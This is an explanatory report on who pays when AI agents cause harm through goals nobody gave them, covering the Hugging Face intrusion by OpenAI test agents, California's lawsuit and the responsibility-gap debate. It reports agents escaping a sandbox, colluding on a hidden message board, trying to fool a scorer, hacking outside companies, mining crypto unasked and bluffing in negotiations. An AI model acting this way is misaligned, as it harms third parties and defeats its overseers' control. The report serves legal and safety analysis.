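# Liability and compensation when an AI agent's harmful goal came from no human

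## How an AI agent comes to pursue a goal nobody gave it, and who could be made to pay

Liability law determines when a person or company that harms someone else must pay compensation. Its rules developed around human conduct, such as driving too fast or selling a ladder with a cracked rung, where a court could say what the person should have done instead. These rules are a poor fit for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. An agent can cause harm while pursuing a goal that its makers did not build in and its users did not request. The victim's losses are as real as if a human had intended them, and the victim bears them unless someone else has to pay.

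### What an agent is, and who stands behind it

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that a company has trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), such a model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it split a large task into steps, store and look up information, and operate outside tools such as search engines, databases and payment systems. An agent can therefore carry out an online fraud, rather than just explain how to run one as a chatbot can.

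Agents differ in how much they do alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adapts a four-level scale from the OECD. At the first level, the system only recommends and a human decides. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. Anyone who approved the harmful action is an obvious defendant, so the hard cases come from the top two levels, where the system can act without approval.

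Every AI agent has a developer, the company that trained the model it runs on, and an operator, the person or company that puts it to work (the "deployer" in European law). Often there is also a separate user, who gives the agent a particular task. The word "agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that software does not qualify. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it adds the qualification "at present".

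### Where the unwanted aim comes from

Sometimes people give an agent the wrong aim. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has since described the usual mistake, in which the instruction leaves out something its author cares about and the system pushes that thing to an extreme. Kolt, who quotes both, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without ruling out any method.

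Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that anticipating every situation would be impossibly costly, so even well-drafted instructions have gaps. Agents do exploit these gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes one test on which leading models put a performance target above legal and safety limits, in some cases while recognising that they were breaking a constraint. When an agent merely follows an instruction too literally, however, its goal still came from a human. The term "self-generated goal" is best kept for an aim that the agent adopted in training or while working and that no person instructed or intended.

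Intermediate goals meet that definition. To finish a long task, an agent sets itself smaller goals, most of which nobody reviews. A respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, recalled a story about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The human goal may have been routine, such as moving from one database system to another. The respondent interpreted the deletion as an item on a checklist that the agent had written for itself.

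In a graver case, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to win approval for it. Nobody had asked for any of this, but the testers contributed to it. According to AISI's explanation, reported by Cyber Daily, a set-up error left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. AISI also said it had not been clear beforehand that models with safety training needed to be told explicitly not to use such deception.

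Training can also leave an agent with a disposition that surfaces only later. Developers reward a system for good results, and the system may learn a pattern that only happened to coincide with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect keys for their own sake as well as to open chests, and another that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and then deforested new environments.

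These are toy worlds, but researchers have found that further training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a language model misbehave broadly, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close test questions lay to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. The retrained model tended to give worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" across 12 combinations of model and data. If this kind of prediction works for agents on real jobs, developers will find it harder to argue in court that they could not have foreseen the harm.

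*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent named ROME that pursued an aim nobody had requested. During training, the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining (using computing power to earn digital money). The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. They then matched the firewall's timestamps against their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. The agent had started those actions itself, diverting processors from training to mining, although no prompt had mentioned mining and the task did not require it. The researchers call this an instrumental side effect of training by trial and error, but why the agent turned to mining in particular remains unclear. Axios' *This AI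 agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that they tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

Agents can also pick up aims from one another. Kolt mentions the risk that agents working for rival online sellers learn to collude. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such cases require tracing the aim to its source. A goal that arose among the agents is self-generated, but if an agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, a human wrongdoer supplied the goal, even if that person is hard to find.

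Some experts object to saying that an AI has goals. One respondent in the survey of 272 attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. The respondent with the database story used "goal" for any harmful course of action that no human intended, whatever its inner nature. This looser usage is enough for the purpose of compensation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the word in a similarly practical way. It describes an agent's objectives as emerging from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, a mixture that no human fully controls or observes, and its argument does not depend on the agent being conscious.

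People still have a good deal of influence over an AI agent they don't fully control. They trained the model, chose its tools and permissions, put it to work and took the profit, even where none of them intended the harm. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* bases a legal test on the difference between control and influence. A flaw in the code traces back to human design, whereas a judgement the system formed itself, from what it learned in its surroundings, traces back only to human influence. Shrestha proposes that courts ask whether the harm came from the system's own judgement and, if it did, whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on it. A court could hold both, one or neither of them liable, and if neither is liable, the victim goes unpaid.

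### Two experiments on persistence and bluffing

Field incidents are poor evidence of how regularly agents depart from their instructions. Gervais and Nay ran two relevant experiments for *The Phantom Agent*. They wanted evidence for the legal argument that courts should attribute an agent's conduct to the people who deploy it, so they looked for the kinds of behaviour from which courts infer intention in humans.

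In the first experiment, an agent had to build a working web service with a login check. Gervais and Nay arranged for software components to be missing, file access to be denied, network ports to clash, and configuration files to become corrupt halfway through. They ran fifty trials and randomised the order and severity of the failures. They logged the agent's reasoning and actions and measured, among other things, how many distinct approaches it tried, how often it succeeded, and how often it shifted to a related but different objective, which they call goal drift.

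None of the fifty trials showed goal drift. Agents rarely repeated a command that had failed; they changed strategy, often referring explicitly to the earlier failure. Those that gave up blamed the obstacles and did not substitute an easier task, and several had already written complete code that could not run in the sabotaged environment. The completion rate was highest in the harshest setting, which combined all four kinds of failure. Gervais and Nay attribute this to agents abandoning the failing tools and starting again, sometimes in another programming language, because small repairs were hopeless there.

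In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, with varying starting conditions. One agent had instructions to keep the cost down, keep its options open and obtain the source code. The other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a contract template or any advice on tactics. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that appeared in neither side's instructions. The agents also consistently bluffed by opening with extreme offers, inventing budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that nobody had given them.

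Neither experiment showed an agent adopting a new final goal. The drift rate was zero, and these agents kept the human's objective while improvising the means, including deceit. This suggests that harm is more likely to come from an agent stubbornly pursuing an ordinary instruction than from one pursuing an aim unconnected with its task. However, fifty trials of one programming job cannot rule out such unconnected aims, and ROME's mining is an example of one.

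Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they worked in controlled environments, that they tested only selected aspects of autonomy, and that their results do not represent all AI systems or uses. They make no claims about consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with minimal human steering. They see this as another example of how much AI systems now do without human direction. It is also a reason for caution, because the experiments were themselves tests of AI agents. The article does not name the models tested and describes most outcomes without figures, so the results are best treated as indicative.

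### Who could pay, and on what ground

A victim could seek compensation from the developer, who shaped the model, the operator, who decided to use the agent and set its permissions, or the user, where there is a separate one, who gave the order. An insurer pays if one of them bought a policy that covers the event, and the state can pay out of public funds. The agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it. That would change only if legislators made it a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, owe debts, sue and be sued, as a human or a company can. Arbel and colleagues propose an arrangement of this kind.

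Developers, operators and users can divide the risk among themselves by contract. Third-party victims have no contract with the developer or the operator, so they need some other ground for a claim.

The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. In English law, the claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm, according to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. Where an agent generated its own goal, the parties will mostly argue about what anyone could have foreseen and what a careful company would have done about it.

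Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. For example, the owner of a tiger must pay for a mauling even if the cage was strong. The claimant must still prove the harm and its cause.

Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. For example, an employer is liable when an employee injures someone in the course of the job. Gabison and Xian distinguish this from careless hiring and careless supervision, which are the employer's own faults. Either might apply to an operator that chose an unsuitable agent or failed to supervise it. They also note that in American law a business is not normally vicariously liable for an independent contractor's wrongs, so much depends on how much control the business had.

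Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. Shrestha sets out the three kinds of defect that American law recognises. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a jammed steering wheel in one car from a batch. A design defect affects every copy, and the claimant generally has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning. Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, but Gabison and Xian observe that deciding whether a design is defective can look much like deciding whether the maker was negligent. Product liability is also harder to apply to software, which resembles a service as much as a product.

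These grounds matter because liability has three purposes. It should compensate the victim; Shrestha cites American courts on restoring injured people to the position they were in before the injury. It should encourage care by making harm expensive for whoever could have prevented it. On one economic theory that Gabison and Xian discuss, liability should therefore fall on the party able to avoid the accident most cheaply, which is seldom the user when an agent has a hidden defect. Liability should also make clear who was in the wrong. An arrangement may serve some of these purposes better than others. For example, a public fund can compensate a victim in full without giving any company a reason to be more careful, while a judgment against a bankrupt firm identifies the wrongdoer but leaves the victim unpaid.

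### The hospital example

An invented case makes the liability regimes easier to compare. A logistics firm with $5 million in assets runs an AI agent on a model that another company developed. The firm tells the agent to cut its computing bill. The agent decides to do so by acquiring computers outside the firm, and it breaks into a hospital's servers. The hospital loses $12 million, and injured patients lose $8 million.

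The firm is both operator and user, and its instruction was lawful and ordinary. The agent itself adopted the intermediate goal of taking over other people's machines, which neither the firm nor the developer intended. The example is plausible even if no such break-in has happened, because ROME diverted processors without a request from anyone, and agents in AISI's tests acted against real outsiders to finish an assignment. The hospital and its patients are third-party victims who have no contract with either company.

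In the large version, agents running on the same model do the same thing to 1,000 hospitals, with the same losses at each.

| | One hospital | 1,000 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' losses | $12 million | $12 billion |
| Patients' losses | $8 million | $8 billion |
| Total | $20 million | $20 billion |

Even in the small version, if a court held the logistics firm liable for the full $20 million loss, the firm's assets would cover at most $5 million. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too little money or insurance to pay what a court awards. The hospital and the patients would then have to seek the other $15 million elsewhere, most likely from the developer. In the large version, the developer faces a thousand such claims and might itself be unable to pay.

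## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the demands for repair

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. The case is unusually well documented. In one respect it should have been easier to resolve than the hospital example, because OpenAI admitted what had happened and had the money to pay, but there is no public sign that anyone has paid Hugging Face for its losses.

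### From the first warnings to the admission

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find a weakness in software and use it to break in. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cybersecurity work, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

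The trouble had begun in May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Agents in training started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server after they got tasks that depended on files they could not reach. By 26 May some agents had found a way onto the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

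A day later, agents reached the internet again by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers, read some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin, and said that it had gone to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement on 20 July, when staff investigating a new alert on its own network found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging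 Face might have had nobody to claim against, like any victim of an agent whose owner cannot be found.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also entered four accounts on four other services, using login details that were already exposed online. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. They also worked through a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's briefing *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, that customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, but Modal's own platform was not breached. Such details would matter in court because a defendant can often reduce what it owes by showing that the victim was careless too.

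### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said that the models had become fixated on the test and had gone to Hugging Face to steal the solutions. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a somewhat different explanation. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another.

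To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular weakness in a target program. Many tasks were impossible because the weakness did not give access to the flag. The test's makers had not intended this, and they estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task.

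The agents did not simply submit the flag, because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face in the hope that data held there would help. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

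METR examined the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Most gave several: 97 cited an interest in the scorer, 89 cited wanting a solution or other private records, 25 cited another agent's assignment or a division of labour among the agents, and 21 cited wanting to help their fellow agents. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway.

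The investigators acknowledge that there was much they could not check. OpenAI set the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, the two issues that would matter most to a court. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that they had misled it. The exact counts are therefore uncertain. The general finding about motive is better supported, because the agents under investigation discussed the scorer constantly and explicitly.

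### How far the goal was the agents' own

OpenAI set the final goal of capturing the flag. It also asked the agents to hack, but only a designated program, and told each agent to use only the specified weakness. Nobody instructed or intended an attack on an outside company, so getting into Hugging Face counts as a self-generated goal. It was an intermediate goal, like taking over other people's computers in the hospital example.

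METR found that some agents went further and risked failing their own task, or ended it early, to gather information for the others. Several reasoned that they had little to lose because they had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Still, an agent that gives up its task to help other agents is no longer just pursuing its instructions too stubbornly. Gervais and Nay saw no such behavior in their fifty trials, where each agent worked alone.

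OpenAI's own contribution was large, much larger than the logistics firm's in the hospital example. It removed the filters, and had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also unintentionally rewarded the model for going out of bounds. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one training run.

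No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI gave them longer to work.

After the incident, OpenAI tested the models with its usual precautions, the software and standing instructions that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI presents this as reassurance about its commercial products, but a claimant's lawyer could use it to argue that OpenAI failed to take an easy precaution. OpenAI could reply that a test of maximum ability has to remove restraints. That reply is good for the software's filters, which would have blocked the test itself. It is much weaker for a standing instruction to leave other people's computers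 alone, because an agent could follow that instruction and still hack the program it was told to hack.

The agents picked the victim, but OpenAI created the conditions in which they were likely to pick one, and that may be enough for a negligence claim. Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact accident, only harm of that general kind. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents taking this test had seized control of one of its own servers. The best counterargument is that OpenAI had responded to that discovery, and that the agents then used a previously unknown weakness. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the message board's significance, although it concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

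### What Hugging Face asked for and what it received

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was conciliatory at first, saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent and praising its cooperation. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes two requests he made later in July. He wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' traces, the full records of what they had done, so that researchers everywhere could study them. He also wanted it to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build defences against such attacks.

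Neither request was a legal claim for compensation. Delangue did not say the $100 million reflected his company's losses, and the computing power would have gone to a community of developers. The Next Web suggests that the request makes sense only if the agents escaped on their own. If an engineer had set up the sandbox badly, it argues, OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund. The law is closer to the reverse, because carelessness is the usual ground for damages. If no reasonable care could have prevented the escape, the victim would recover nothing unless some form of strict liability applied.

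OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web reported on them. A month later, it partly met the request for the agents' traces. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, let METR quote no more than thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. Outside researchers therefore got a detailed account of the traces but not the full traces. OpenAI has not publicly committed to the $100 million.

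Hugging Face did get help with its defences. When it investigated the intrusion, it tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attacker's code. It had to use an open Chinese model on its own servers instead. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models with fewer restrictions, and the two companies investigated the intrusion together. The access fixes this problem for future intrusions, but it does not pay for the work that Hugging Face's staff put into this one.

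OpenAI also told the maker of the flawed software about the weaknesses its agents had found, and contacted the owners of services where agents had used exposed accounts. Such notices cost little and can help the recipient a lot, because a company that does not know about a break-in cannot change its passwords, warn its customers or sue. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI thanked Hugging Face for its collaboration but did not apologize.

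The incident was still expensive for OpenAI. By early August, it had used 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, used experts' estimates to value that time at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also stopped all work on the research model and on others derived from it. Losses like these give a company a reason to be more careful, which is one purpose of liability, but they don't compensate victims.

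Hugging Face was also better placed than most victims. It is well known in the industry, it could ask for technical help, and its chief executive could put pressure on OpenAI by posting in public. An injured patient in the hospital example would need money rather than computing power or access to a model.

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states also jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company subpoenas for information and sued it in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

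The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring that it did not deliver. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large, such as polluting a river. The state alleges that OpenAI's conduct endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

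Much of the factual background is undisputed because OpenAI published it. OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, that it had switched off safeguards for the test and that it had seen earlier warning signs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and broke its own policies, and that it obstructed the state's inquiry by answering the subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents. On both sides' accounts, OpenAI found out days after the attack had ended, but the accounts differ over how. On the state's account, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July.

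The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count does not show how serious each episode was, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to supply the details. Some episodes affected outsiders. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists cases involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state says that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. No court has yet tested these allegations, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

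OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published reports, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI's complaint about being the only defendant is fair. Anthropic reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found that its Claude models had broken into three real companies during tests, and the AISI tests produced similar conduct. But the reply does little to rebut the charge of carelessness, because if every major laboratory has identified a risk, it is hard for any of them to call it unforeseeable.

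Most of the remedies California seeks would not go to victims. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. These penalties are a punishment, and the money goes to public authorities.

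The size of the penalties would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, a trivial amount for a company of that size. If it instead counted each person who had read a misleading promise about safety, a million readers would bring the penalties to $2.5 billion per defendant.

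Only the request for restitution could lead to victims being paid. It seeks an order to restore money that people and organisations lost through OpenAI's practices. But restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally means giving back what the defendant obtained from the claimant. A customer who paid for a service because of a false promise might recover the price. Hugging Face's main losses, such as staff time and repairs, are not money that OpenAI received, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim for damages to recover them.

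The same remedies would do little in the hospital example. If a court counted each break-in as one violation, the penalty for one hospital would be $2,500 per defendant, against losses of $20 million. For 1,000 hospitals, the penalty would be $2.5 million per defendant, against losses of $20 billion. The hospitals and their patients would receive none of the penalty money.

### Whose intent counts when a program breaks in

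Forlini reports that when OpenAI's staff described the incident at a security conference in August, they repeatedly stressed that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend". A negligence claim does not require intent, and section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code rules out an AI's autonomy as a defence. But the company's lack of intent could be decisive in a criminal case.

The main American law against hacking is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its central offences apply to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Act punishes some intruders for damage they caused recklessly, or even without fault, but only if the intrusion itself was intentional. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, prosecutors would have had little difficulty proving that the intrusion was intentional.

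When an AI agent causes harm, it is unclear whose state of mind to examine. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test in which the agents would break into programs inside the sandbox. There is no evidence that anyone there wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, or knew at the time that they had. Prosecutors could argue that staff deliberately avoided learning about the danger when they restarted the tests on 7 July. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but misjudging a warning is not enough, and OpenAI had at least tried to fix the weaknesses it knew about.

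The agents' own reasoning looks much more incriminating. They noted that the attack was outside their task and went ahead, and a court would readily infer intention if a human did the same. But nobody can prosecute an agent, and a company's criminal intent normally comes from the people who work for it. Forlini notes that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents are entities in their own right or an extension of the company. No court has decided the question, but one that took the second view would have to hold that OpenAI intended an attack that no human at the company knew was happening.

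The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* takes the simpler view that the crime traces back to the people who chose the goal and deployed the system, however much automation lay in between. This is a sound argument about causation and a good reason to make the company pay. It does not establish the intent that the Act requires, because a person can cause an intrusion without meaning to.

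This gap affects compensation as well as punishment. The Act lets victims sue for damages, typically if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they can sue only someone who violated the Act, so a civil claim raises the same question about intent. Congress also barred claims under this provision for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence law for its most natural complaint, that OpenAI trained and contained its agents carelessly.

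## Whether anyone is to blame: the responsibility gap

The puzzle about whose intent counts resembles an older problem in moral philosophy called the responsibility gap. If no human wanted the harm, foresaw it or could have stopped it, perhaps nobody is to blame for it. Even then, the victim can still receive compensation.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from ordinary machines. The maker's instructions describe what a machine will do, and an operator who follows them takes control of it and accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that. In both cases responsibility depends on control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among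 alternatives.

Learning machines, Matthias argued, upset this arrangement. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines do not have enough control over what the machines later do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

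Most of the article defends the claim about lost control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error in it, but one who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and has to test it from the outside. If the machine goes on learning by trial and error while it works, those tests go out of date, and mistakes become part of how it improves. If it acts out of its maker's sight, the maker may learn of a fault too late to step in.

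One of Matthias's examples comes close to a self-generated goal. Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a child. Nobody told it to gallop, just as nobody told the agent in the hospital example to take over other people's computers.

Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to deal with the gap in morality and law. But he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability as one thing, and his own footnotes show why that is a mistake. In one, he notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. In another, he accepts that a maker of self-adjusting lifts might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning. Victims could therefore be compensated even if Matthias was right about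 control.

### War crimes and the wish to punish

Matthias said little about why the machine cannot be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took up that question with the case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and in any case they did not make the decision. The officer who ordered the mission did not choose the target. Blaming the aircraft makes sense only if someone could punish it, which would require that people take its suffering seriously and feel that they had wronged it if it later proved innocent. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

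*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues against the view that a machine can never be at fault. But the hospital cannot collect compensation from an agent that owns nothing, even if the agent is to blame.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher turned from war to everyday accidents. People who suffer harm look for a culprit and want them punished in proportion to their guilt. Danaher cites experiments in which even people who said they favoured deterrence tended to punish according to what they thought the offender deserved. As robots cause more harm, the desire for punishment will more often go unmet, because robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk.

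Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap, and worries that it will lead the public to find scapegoats or lose faith in the law. There is some precedent in the 2008 financial crisis, when many people were not satisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished. A strict believer in deserved punishment might still see no problem with the gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it.

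Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of decisions in which every option is seriously wrong. The logistics firm faced no such dilemma and was trying to reduce its computing bill.

Danaher thinks the gap in blame is real and hard to close, but is much more optimistic about compensation. Strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund could compensate victims without anyone having to find a culprit.

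### Whether releasing the agent is choice enough

Matthias's argument is weakest where it claims that developers lose control of the agent. A developer cannot predict everything an agent will do, but it decides whether to release the agent and how thoroughly to test it first. We would blame someone who throws bricks off a roof blindfolded partly because they cannot know where the bricks will land.

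Sparrow considered a military version of this reply. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow answered that a weapon able to choose its own targets is different, and compared its programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. But grown children become responsible for their own actions, which an AI agent does not. Its developer can also usually retrain or withdraw it.

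Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is better, because a child can choose a target without being fully responsible for the choice. But when a child soldier kills civilians, most people blame the commander who armed the child. International law treats recruiting children under fifteen as a war crime, whatever the children do afterwards.

Matthias anticipated the objection that makers at least know the odds of an error. He replies in a footnote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't rule out error, and so doesn't settle who is responsible. This sets the standard too high, because drunk drivers also know only that a crash is more likely, not that they will crash, and that doesn't excuse them.

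It is harder to say whether a company is to blame when it did not know the odds but perhaps should have. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, sets out two philosophers' views. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance excuses people unless it resulted from something they did while knowing it was wrong. George Sher holds that people can be to blame without ever realising they were doing wrong, if their ignorance came from their own attitudes and habits. A developer that sincerely trusted poor tests would be innocent on Zimmerman's view, but perhaps not on Sher's. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that much of the dispute about AI repeats old disagreements of this sort, which better engineering will not settle.

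Danaher rejects the idea that releasing any highly autonomous machine is reckless, since people do not say this of other useful devices that sometimes cause harm. This seems right. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that there is no responsibility gap. If those who designed, made or regulated the machine failed to keep its risks to a morally acceptable level, they are indirectly to blame for the harm. Otherwise the harm was blameless, so there is no culprit to find.

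Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object to a similar argument that compares AI to bridges. A bridge can collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. But engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge is, while people dispute what it is for AI.

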